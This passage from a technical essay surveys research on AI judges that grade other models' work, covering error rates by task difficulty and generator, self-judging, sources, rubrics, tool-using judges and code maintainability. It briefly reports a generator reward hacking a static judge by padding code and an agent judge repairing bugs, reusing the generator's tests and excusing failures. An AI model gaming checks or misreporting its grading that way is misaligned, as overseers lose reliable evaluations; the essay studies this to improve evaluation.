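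*Hard2Verify* seems to show the reverse, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right when writing them. But this is a low bar. A judge that accepts every step would match the share that were right, and a judge that rejects more faulty steps than good ones would exceed it.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) compared four models as solvers and as judges of pairs of answers. Overall, three of the four did about equally well in both roles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better as a judge. All four were worse at judging than solving in coding, but better at judging in maths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but reliably picked the correct program in only 64% of the pairs, while GPT-4o scored 59% as a solver in maths and 75% as a judge. These comparisons are rough, because a model can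 pick the better of two programs by guessing but will almost never write a working one that way.

A judge doesn't strictly need to be able to do the task it grades, but if it can't answer a question, its unaided verdicts on answers to that question deserve little trust. A correct reference answer can make up for most of that weakness. A judge that can do the task still needs testing, because it may not apply that ability when grading.

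### When the generator gets stronger

The generator's strength mainly affects how many errors the judge catches. To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong response per problem from each. In maths, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. It accepted correct responses at nearly the same rate regardless of which model had written them.

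One of their examples shows the difference. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the case with an odd sum and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but the rest of its solution was consistent and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution, even though it had just solved the problem correctly.

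Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, which a judge can see without knowing the answer. Strong generators tend to make one early mistake and reason well from there, so a judge that follows the reasoning step by step finds nothing wrong unless it checks the starting point.

This greatly affects what a user receives. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pieces of work are correct and the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is 0.9, so it accepts 450 of the correct pieces.

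- With a TNR of 0.68, it also accepts 160 faulty pieces. Of the 610 it accepts, 74% are correct.
- With a TNR of 0.17, it also accepts 415 faulty pieces. Of the 865 it accepts, 52% are correct.

In the second case the judge has raised the share of correct work from 50% to 52%, which is hardly worth paying for.

A stronger generator can still be the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes. If 80% of its work is correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct work and rejects 17% of incorrect work, then 81% of the accepted work is correct, compared with 74% for the weaker generator. But the quality now comes from the generator, and someone who credits the judge will be unprepared for a hard batch.

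Later work mostly supports the pattern. Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with two reasoning models as judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, and error detection still fell as generators improved. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested 19 reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a written verdict. For 16 of them, wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The paper treats this as a calibration problem, which suggests that resetting the threshold for each generator could help, although a judge that only answers yes or no has no threshold to reset.

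The number of problems a generator solves is only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to catch. In *Hard2Verify*, the judges caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. But the errors hardest to catch came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions.

A judge's score can depend heavily on which model wrote the test items. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on flawed answers written by GPT-4o, then on flawed answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were meant to be equally subtle. Judges scored up to 40 points lower on the second set. Their ranking stayed much the same on four of the five measures that could be compared, so a test on one generator's errors can help choose between judges, but it can't predict how many of another generator's errors the chosen judge will catch.

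The evidence supports the prediction that a fixed judge catches a smaller share of errors as generators improve, which is the basis for the claim that a judge must be as strong as the generator. The gap in strength also limits how many human labels a judge can save. But equal strength does not guarantee safety, because the judge and the generator may then be the same model.

### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

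*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, on nine benchmarks. The models judged their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family (such as a large Llama judging a small one) and solutions from other families.

The paper measures verifier gain, which it defines as the share of accepted work that is correct minus the share of all work that is correct. The gain is 24 percentage points in the first case above and 2 in the second. Gains were largest when a model judged work from other model families and smallest when it judged its own. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more of their own and their family's errors, but slightly fewer errors from other families.

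Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a model accepted another model's mistakes more readily when their solutions were more alike. Second, reasoning models already check their work while they solve, so a second check by the same model adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Gains were also larger for logic and maths than for questions that depend on knowledge, as in the experiments by Davis and colleagues.

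People often call this self-preference, which suggests that the judge recognises its own style and favours it. Some of the evidence fits that description. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, with every kind of reference answer tested. The difference shrank when the judge saw an expert's answer.

But a judge can also misjudge its own answers without favouring them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o had written both answers in every pair. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude's own answers, its score fell to 44.8%. Claude had written both answers in each new pair, so a preference for its own style couldn't explain its choices. Other judges' scores also fell on these pairs, but by only 1 to 7 points. Most likely, the gaps in ability that led Claude to write wrong answers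 also kept it from recognising them.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. As judges of their own answers, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

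Hiding the proposed answer and having the judge solve the problem afresh didn't fix this. In 79% of cases, the judge's new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it, so comparing the two answers would have caught only about a fifth of these errors.

A narrower check worked better. The model first gave its own answer without seeing the proposed one. If the two differed, the researchers reduced the disagreement to one visible detail, and a fresh copy of the model looked for that detail without seeing either answer. The check withdrew 24% of the false accepts, but also 12% of the correct ones.

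Choosing a judge from another model family is sensible, but it doesn't make the judge's errors independent of the generator's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, mostly fail on the same maths problems. A panel of judges has the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, reports that the votes of nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes.

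### Faults that a weaker judge can catch

If a judge needs only enough ability to spot the fault, a model should sometimes catch errors in tasks it can't do. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) found this in tax cases. Without reasoning step by step, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet worked out the right amount in 30% and 18% of ordinary cases. When the facts of a case contradicted each other, one model declined to answer 7.4% of the time and the other 43.2%. A separate verification step raised these rates to 70.7% and 78.4%. The verification figures cover only contradictory cases, so anyone using such a step should also count how many sound cases it wrongly stops.

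A judge can find a contradiction by reading what is on the page, but to notice a missing step it has to work out how the argument should have gone, which is close to doing the task itself. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges read worked solutions in which the researchers had either invented a supporting fact or deleted a necessary step. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with invented facts but only 4.7% of those with a missing step, compared with 2.0% of the intact ones. The best rate for missing steps was 22%, from a much smaller model.

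Some omissions are easier to detect. In the database example from the first section, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected that an agent had never compared its new query with the original. The instruction not to change the results indicated what to check.

Smaller models also judge better than their problem-solving ability suggests when they are given more specific instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on Olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the gap came from flawed proofs, which the smaller models accepted 13 percentage points more often.

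The smaller judges typically missed an error either by repeating the flawed reasoning and agreeing with it, or by silently filling a gap in the proof and then passing it. One prompt used the second habit as a test, telling the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

The researchers ran 12 calls with this kind of prompt and accepted a proof only if at least 8 of them approved it. On one of the three test sets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. The small model didn't quite manage this alone, because a stronger system, Claude Code, had searched for the prompts in advance. The method also takes 12 times as many calls, so the smaller judge may not be cheaper.

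A prompt can hurt a judge's accuracy as much as help it. One that demanded strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points because it led the model to reject correct proofs. That drop is more than twice the gap between the best and worst judges in the study.

Training can also separate judging from solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions also became much better at checking other models' solutions. On JudgeBench, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained as a judge scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary model.

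The gap between small and large judges also depends on how much they have to read. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on yes/no criteria with human labels. The judges assessed either a research report of about 7,000 tokens (word pieces) or a coding agent's log, which averaged 49,000 tokens.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on research reports | Balanced accuracy on coding logs |
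| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| People, before they settled disagreements | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The small Qwen model is 7 points behind the best judge on reports but 18 points behind on coding logs. A coding log is harder to judge because the evidence for one criterion may be spread over many tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. The best models come close to individual human graders on both.

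A judge needs only enough ability to spot the fault, but how much that is depends on the fault. Spotting a contradiction or an unmet criterion in a short report may take little ability, while spotting a missing step or a false starting assumption can take as much as doing the task itself. Nobody knows in advance which faults a generator will produce, so weaker judges are worth testing, but there is no reason to trust them before they have been tested.

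The material a judge is shown may matter more than how capable the judge is. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. Across seven benchmarks, the material they showed the judge made more difference than the choice of judge.

### How far the results apply to newer models

The best-known results come from models older than those people now use as judges. Work with newer reasoning models supports some of these results, but others have only indirect support.

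| Result | Models in the main study | Evidence from newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges do worse on questions they can't answer | GPT-4o and four open models (Krumdick and colleagues) | Indirect: among 29 judges, including GPT-5, judging proofs roughly tracks ability in maths (Pandit and colleagues) |
| Harder problems lower the TPR | GPT-4o and 14 open models (Zhou and colleagues) | Also true of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode |
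| Stronger generators make errors harder to catch | The same 15 models | True of both Qwen3 thinking models; partly true of errors by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Models are poor judges of their own work | 37 open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 (Lu and colleagues) | True of six small medical-image models (Jin and colleagues) |
| Small judges can come close to frontier judges | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models (Naik and colleagues) | True of research reports but not of coding logs, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the judges (Peng and colleagues) |

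The directions of these effects are more likely to last than the numbers. Thinking for longer helps judges. In *Hard2Verify*, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high lifted its score from 61 to 75 on a scale that penalises lopsided judges. But the reasoning models were also worse at detecting errors from stronger generators, and generators are improving too. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer judge than any in the table, made many mistakes on the Lean statements in the previous section.

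### Testing a candidate judge

A judge's error rates change with both task difficulty and the generator, so a single accuracy figure can hide the cases where the judge fails. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that pooling judge accuracy across tasks biased its forecasts for this reason. A useful test therefore reports results separately for each combination of difficulty and generator.

1. **Collect real tasks with trusted labels.** Keep the items on which qualified people disagree in a separate group instead of deleting them. They show what the judge does with unclear cases.
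2. **Sort the tasks into easy, medium and hard.** Where a crisp check exists, use the average success rate of several models. Elsewhere, use expert ratings or the time an expert needs. Don't rely on the candidate judge's own success rate alone, since a task can be hard for one model only.
3. **Gather work from every generator the judge will grade.** Use the mistakes these generators really make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. Where possible, take correct and faulty work on the same tasks from each generator, so that the comparison isn't distorted by one generator failing only on harder tasks.
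4. **Have the judge do the tasks itself.** Use a fresh session without the generator's work. Then compare its verdicts on tasks it could do with those on tasks it couldn't. A large gap means that it needs a reference answer.
5. **Run the judge exactly as it will run in use.** Keep the same prompt, reasoning effort and material, and hide the generator's name. Include at least one judge from another family and one cheaper judge.
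6. **Calculate the TPR and TNR for each combination.** Then work out how much of the accepted work would be correct, where b is the share of correct work expected in real use:

   b × TPR ÷ (b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR))

The number of faulty items needed depends on the size of the change to be detected. Twenty from each generator are enough to reveal a fall in the true negative rate (TNR) from 0.68 to 0.17. Reliably detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 takes almost 300 from each.

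The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. The test used 50 correct and 50 faulty items for each row.

| Generator and difficulty | Correct before judging (b) | TPR | TNR | Correct among accepted work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old generator, easy | 90% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 98% |
| Old generator, medium | 60% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 85% |
| Old generator, hard | 20% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 38% |
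| New generator, easy | 97% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 99% |
| New generator, medium | 80% | 0.94 | 0.44 | 87% |
| New generator, hard | 40% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 39% |

The rows justify different decisions, although the judge looks mediocre but usable when all 600 items are pooled (TPR 0.88, TNR 0.59). Easy work from either generator could be released on the judge's approval alone, unless a single false accept would be very harmful. On medium tasks, using the judge brings a gain of 25 points for the old generator but only 7 for the new one.

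On hard tasks, most of the work the judge accepts is wrong with either generator. With the new generator, the judge accepts 80% of the faulty work and only 76% of the correct work, so the accepted work contains a slightly larger share of faulty work than the judge was given. A judge raises the share of correct work only if its TPR and TNR add up to more than 1. Hard tasks should go to a person, or to a judge that has a reference answer and has passed the same test. When the generator changes, the test needs faulty items from the new one.

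## Giving the judge answers, criteria and a working product to test

A judge that does badly in such a test may only lack something to check the work against. This can be the source that the work had to follow, a reference answer, a rubric, or a tool for trying out the product. With a source or a reference answer, the judge can compare two texts instead of solving the task. A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. A tool shows what the product does, so the judge doesn't have to infer it from the code. The generator may have the same source and rubric, but it has to meet every requirement at once, while the judge can check them one at a time.

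### The source comes first

The text message about the pool gives the wrong time, 8 am, but nobody could tell without comparing it with the notice.

In a real example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The generator had three web passages to work from and replied that they didn't settle the question. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, it pointed to one that listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

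A better judge doesn't make up for a missing source document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged 1,100 factual claims. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5–58.7% with the claim alone and 77.5–79.5% with the source document, so the worst judge with the document beat the best one without it by almost 19 percentage points.

The judge doesn't need the whole source. In a test on answers to questions, it found 92.7% of the errors with the full source and 90.8% with only the three sentences closest to each claim, about a ninth of the text. The shorter version raised false complaints slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source's sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint cut false complaints to 2.88, and the judge found almost as many errors.

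Other material can make a judge worse:

- **The wrong source.** With a document from a different question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right one they fell to 7.5.
- **The question without the source.** On another set of questions, the judge rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Perhaps the question prompted it to form its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only a guess.
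- **A summary of the source.** When the judge had to restate a long document before judging, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%.

The large effect of the source deserves more trust than the small differences between ways of presenting it. Many of these finer results come from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some from a single run. Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the target.

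### When the generator acts on the judge's comments

A missing source does more damage if the generator revises its work in response to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements.

| What the generator received | Requirements met after one revision |
| --- | --- |
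| Comments from a judge that saw only the draft | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no comments | 87% |
| Comments from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| The program's exact list of failures | 90% |

Following the uninformed judge's comments, the generator fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. With no comments it fixed 98 and broke 56.

Few people would hide the whole task from a judge, but many judges are given the user's request without the standing instructions that the generator also had to follow. In a smaller test of this, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

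Revision can also do harm when the generator gets no comments. On arithmetic problems, telling it to revise cut its share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%.

### When a reference answer helps

Giving the judge a reference answer works well when a question has only one right answer. Krumdick and colleagues found large gains on finance and maths questions, and Kumar and colleagues found large gains on factual questions. Their judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% when given only the question, 85.2% with the relevant background text and 91.9% with the reference answer.

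For news summaries, the reference did harm:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 56.5% |
| A good reference summary | 55.2% |
| The article | 76.9% |
| The article and the reference summary | 61.8% |

When the judge was given a reference summary as well as the article, it rejected 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. A good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge seems to have treated such facts as unsupported even though it could have confirmed them in the article. It may have relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article.

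The pool notice carries the same risk. If the reference is "The pool is closed from 5 pm Friday to 9 am Monday", a judge might reject a draft that correctly adds "for repairs". A reference shows one good answer but not how far other good answers may differ from it. For open-ended tasks, turning the reference into a list of facts that every answer must contain is probably safer.

### What a rubric adds

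A rubric mainly tells the judge what counts as a fault. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of requirements, false complaints fell by about 3.6 per error-free answer, but the judge found no more errors. The whole gain in errors found came from giving the judge the source. A long list can also increase false alarms. In a separate test, a list of 25 kinds of fault raised them by 19 points, while raising the share of errors the judge found by 7.7 points.

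A rubric includes only the criteria its writers thought of, and it can't give a judge the knowledge needed to apply them. For example, a judge that can't follow a proof gains little from being asked "Is step 4 valid?"

Experts should write the criteria. The essay *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that they decide which pieces of information an answer must contain, and that the model only check whether each one is there. If a model writes the list too, it may leave out the same things as the generator. The essay also claims that no prompt or rubric can fix a judge that works from a single prompt. That is probably too strong, since Naik and colleagues brought a small judge close to frontier level with better prompts.

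### Good at ranking models, poor at single contests

Qwen Team tested a rubric judge on web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks. The judge received each page's code and screenshots and scored the page from 0 to 10 on about 26 criteria per task. More than a third of the criteria concerned whether the page's functions worked.

The two Qwen judges ranked the eight models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 for one judge and 0.91 for the other. But in comparisons between two models' pages for the same task, the judges picked the same result as people in only 34–41% of 15,698 cases.

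The high correlations are based on only eight models, which form 28 pairs. Qwen Team also reports Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The values of 0.714 and 0.786 correspond to (24 − 4) ÷ 28 and (25 − 3) ÷ 28, so one judge put four pairs in the wrong order and the other put three. The gap between the correlations of 0.81 and 0.91 therefore reflects a difference of one misordered pair.

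An invented example shows how a judge can rank models well and still do badly on single contests. Suppose people prefer model A's page in 45% of contests and model B's in 25%, and call the other 30% ties. The judge never declares a tie. It picks A 60% of the time, regardless of which page people preferred. It then agrees with people in

0.45 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 37% of contests.

Each pair of models was compared about 560 times on average. Over that many comparisons, a judge that picks A 60% of the time will almost certainly rank A above B, as people do, even though it can't tell which of two particular pages is better.

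The real judges may be better than this, depending on how many ties there were and how they were counted. In its description of the test, Qwen Team doesn't say how it counted them. Ties almost certainly lowered the agreement rate, because a judge that agreed with people less than half the time would be unlikely to rank the models correctly if every contest had a winner. A judge that combines 26 marks will rarely produce an exact tie, so most contests that people called a tie would count as disagreements. If people called 40% of contests ties, 41% agreement would mean that the judge was right in about two thirds of the rest. If they called 20% ties, it would be right in about half of the rest, which is no better than chance.

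Until someone publishes the ties, the result supports using this judge to compare models over hundreds of tasks, but not to choose between two pages. It also doesn't show how much the rubric helped, because every judge in the published comparison had one, though Qwen Team credits the rubric with bringing the judge's verdicts closer to people's.

### Letting the judge use the product

Some faults don't appear in any text or screenshot. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a judge may have to gather. One is the state of a system, such as which files an agent really changed. The other is outside knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. The survey calls a judge an agent if it runs its own checks and uses the findings in its verdict, so polling the same judge several times doesn't qualify. Among 34 tool-using judges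 in the survey, the most common tools were code execution and search.

Qwen Team's interactive judge for web pages works in four steps:

1. **Prepare.** The system lists the page's elements and the keys it responds to, and draws up critical and minor criteria from the user's request.
2. **Plan.** A model writes the complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key.
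3. **Run.** Playwright, a program that controls a web browser, carries out the actions. It records the screen, changes to the page and error messages.
4. **Score.** A judge model looks at frames from the recording, along with the code, and scores the page against the criteria.

Writing the whole plan at once takes less compute than deciding after every click, and one bad decision doesn't lead to the next. But the plan can't adapt, so if an unexpected pop-up covers the page, the remaining clicks may miss their targets and the judge could mark the page down for it.

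Qwen Team compared this judge with two static ones as a source of rewards in training. With the static judges, the generator learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer styling and script code, a form of reward hacking. The static rubric judge's instructions suggest how this can happen. It was told to assess interactive features from the code, so it could mistake a page with a lot of menu code for one with a working menu. With the interactive judge, which opens the menu, the code stayed about the same length and the generator scored higher on test tasks.

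Qwen Team also used the interactive judge to choose training examples, keeping the best of four pages for each task. After training on these pages, the generator scored 84 on a test graded by people, up from 78. Its score on an automated benchmark also rose, from 1509 to 1545, but this is weaker evidence because the benchmark appears to use the same kind of judge and its scores varied by up to 30 points when the team repeated parts of the process.

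### What goes wrong when the judge is an agent

For whole software projects, Qwen Team let the judge decide for itself what to check. The judge drew up a checklist from the specification, inspected the code and gave an overall score. Existing tests provided the trusted labels for 104 projects. The team found four bad habits and changed the instructions to correct each one:

- The judge read the code without running it, or wrote tests too simple to reveal bugs.
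- It tested single functions but never the whole program, so a project that couldn't even start might get a good score.
- It repaired the generator's bugs before grading, ran the generator's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for failures.
- It read so much code that it lost sight of the parts that mattered.

The judge picked the best of up to four versions of a project 57.9% of the time after the first correction and 67.4% after the fourth. The team then added long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures, and the figure fell to 59.6%. Some of this variation is probably noise, because what seems to be the same model with the same instructions scored 62.6% in another comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 did best in that comparison, with 70.4%.

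Tools show what a product does, but someone still has to decide what it should do and which parts to try. Qwen Team says that its automated judges still struggle to assess how smooth an animation feels or how polished a design looks. You et al. add that if a judge starts from a flawed rubric or extracts the wrong facts, the error carries into every later check. They compared five of these judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, which may give a judge little reason to look for outside evidence.

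### A weaker judge can help a stronger generator

Some improvements need no new material. In April 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 make five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, then chose which attempt to submit. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 86.4%, a gain of about four tasks out of 89.

Three changes made Gemini a better judge. In Kwok and colleagues' fuller paper from July, each change improved how often it picked the successful attempt out of a pair:

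- **Finer scores.** This is the averaging over 20 possible marks from the first section, which added about four points.
- **Repeated checks.** Averaging 16 checks instead of relying on one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%.
- **Separate criteria.** Gemini judged whether the attempt met the specification, whether the output had the right form and whether the log showed errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2–76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

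In 100 repeated comparisons of the two attempts at the slow database query, an ordinary five-point judge gave both the same mark 88 times and preferred the right one 12 times. If coin tosses broke the ties, it would be right about 56 times. The 20-mark version was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. The finer scores made the judge's slight preference for the right attempt clear enough to use, but they also led it to choose the wrong attempt at times, which the five-point judge never did.

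These results count against the claim that a judge must be as strong as the generator, at least for choosing among attempts. Choosing is easier than deciding whether a piece of work is good enough, because the judge only has to rank a successful attempt first. It submits an attempt even when all five have failed.

A more capable model still helps. Gemini's accuracy on a single check rose from 74.7% to 80.1% when it read GPT-5.5's analysis of each attempt before scoring it. GPT-5.5 reached only 74.9% when it gave ordinary marks by itself, partly because of ties. The best results came from combining a stronger model's reasoning with a finer scale. The finer scale requires a judge whose provider reveals the probability of each mark, and the providers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't reveal these probabilities.

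With GPT-5.5 as the generator, using Gemini as the judge to choose among attempts raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect choice among the same attempts would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini captured a little over a third of the possible gain.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by as much as 12 points but hardly changed the agents' ranking. The exact success rates are therefore unreliable, and a gain of three or four tasks is small compared with 28 defective ones. The improvement in picking the better attempt from a pair is stronger evidence that the method works, although it depends on the same tests.

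### An order in which to try the aids

The judge's mistakes in the test from the previous section show which aids are worth trying. This order runs roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Step | Aid | Errors it can reduce | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The source and all the instructions the generator had | Missed contradictions, invented facts, ignored requirements | A longer prompt |
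| 2 | A citation for every complaint | False complaints | Almost none |
| 3 | Finer scores | Ties between attempts | Almost none, if the provider reveals the probabilities |
| 4 | A short rubric | Complaints about things that don't matter, overlooked requirements | An expert's time for each type of task |
| 5 | A reference answer, if only one answer is right | Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected | An expert's time for each task |
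| 6 | Repeated checks | Verdicts that change from run to run | One more call per check |
| 7 | A planned set of actions in the running product | Features that look finished but don't work | A test environment and several model calls |
| 8 | An agent that chooses its own checks | Faults that appear only after following up an earlier finding | The most model calls, and time spent correcting its habits |

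It makes sense to add one aid at a time and rerun the test on the same items, measuring both how often the judge accepts correct work and how often it catches errors. With a longer rubric, for example, the judge may catch more errors but reject much more good work.

The type of error matters more than the order of the steps. If the judge keeps passing pages with buttons that don't work, someone should go straight to step 7, because another 15 readings of the same code won't show what happens after a click. If the judge has the right material and still misses a gap in an argument, the reasoning probably needs a stronger model or a person.

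## Judging whether code will be maintainable

Code is maintainable if developers can later extend, test and debug it without much trouble. Running a program shows whether it works today, but not how hard it will be to change. A judge has to predict this from the code, because the evidence comes months later, when developers try to change it.

The prediction also depends on things outside the code. A shortcut does no harm in a script that nobody will touch again, but it may cause days of extra work in a payment system that changes every month. Code that follows one team's conventions may look out of place in another team's project. A judge given only a patch (a proposed change to the code) has no information about the team's conventions or plans.

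### Two patches that pass the same tests

Suppose an online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders of €50 or more. The rule affects the basket page, the checkout, the confirmation email and the invoice. One patch puts the rule in a function that all four places call:

```python
def ships_free(order):
    return order.total >= 50
```

The other patch writes the rule out four times:

```python
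free = order.total >= 50               # basket page
fee = 0 if order.total >= 50 else 5    # checkout
show_fee = order.total < 50            # confirmation email
show_fee = order.total_cents < 5000    # invoice
```

For each place, one test checks that delivery is charged on a €49.99 order and another checks that it's free on a €50 order. Both patches pass all eight tests.

Six months later, the shop raises the limit to €60. A developer searches the code for "total >= 50" and edits whatever turns up.

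| | Shared function | Four copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines that need changing | 1 | 4 |
| Lines the search finds | 1 | 2 |
| Old tests that now fail | All four at €50 | Two of the four at €50 |

With the shared function, the test failures prompt the developer to update the tests, which then confirm that all four places follow the new rule. With the copies, the tests for the email and the invoice still pass because they check for the old limit. A customer with a €55 order then pays €5 for delivery at the checkout, but the email and invoice show no delivery fee.

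The shared function isn't always the better choice. If it takes 10 minutes longer to write and saves 30 minutes at each later change, it saves time on average only if the expected number of later changes is more than one third, as it would be with a 40% chance of one change. If the invoice has to follow a separate tax rule that also happens to use €50, a shared function would tie together two rules that should change independently.

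A judge can't determine whether the limit will change, but it can detect that the same condition appears in four places, in two different units. If it has access to the whole project, it can also check whether there is an existing function for delivery rules that the patch doesn't use. A specific question, such as "Which lines have to change if the limit rises to €60?", probably works better than asking whether the code is maintainable, because someone can count the lines in the answer.

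### Checks for known faults in structure

Coding models often duplicate code when one general version would do. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 configurations, each a model used either directly or as an agent, on 21 small C++ projects. One task was to extend an addition function to more types of number. By the paper's main count, 17 of the 23 configurations wrote a separate copy of the function for each type (a table in the same paper gives 13). The copies passed every test, although one generic definition would have covered all the types.

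The researchers used a second program, hidden from the models, to check the structure of the code. Of 483 attempts across all tasks, 239 passed the tests, but 64 of those (27%) failed the structural check. The configurations passed both the tests and the structural check in 53.5% of attempts at tasks with a single change, but in only 20.6% of attempts at tasks where several changes built on each other.

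Each task targets one of nine aspects of maintainability. Rewritten as questions, they make a reasonable first rubric for a judge:

| Question | Attempts that passed both checks |
| --- | --- |
| Does a small change in requirements affect only one place? | 48% |
| Does the patch reuse what the project already has? | 32% |
| Does each part of the code have a single job? | 15% |
| Can new behaviour fit in without special cases? | 41% |
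| Are interfaces narrow enough to swap one implementation for another? | 26% |
| Does each module depend only on what it needs? | 4% |
| Can a test control the clock and random numbers? | 45% |
| Is it clear which part of the code controls changing data? | 59% |
| Is the core logic separate from logging and file access? | 48% |

Each percentage is based on only two or three tasks, so the differences are rough. The instructions also didn't mention maintainability, so the results show what models do when nobody asks for it.

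These checks give clear results but are narrow. In a task about filtering records, the checking program searches the new code for number-parsing functions, a sign that the model has written a second parser instead of using the project's own. Zhu and colleagues tried each check on good solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses before using it. Still, a check could reject a good design that they didn't foresee or miss a shortcut that was coded differently. Someone also has to write a new check for every task.

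General formulas don't require that work, but they measure less. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that model-written code followed style rules such as line length and naming more strictly than human code, but scored lower on a maintainability index that reflects cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through the code. The models' patches were also shorter, so neither tidiness nor brevity is good evidence of maintainable code. But the shop's four copies would barely affect an index of this kind, because each one is simple.

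### What maintainers reject

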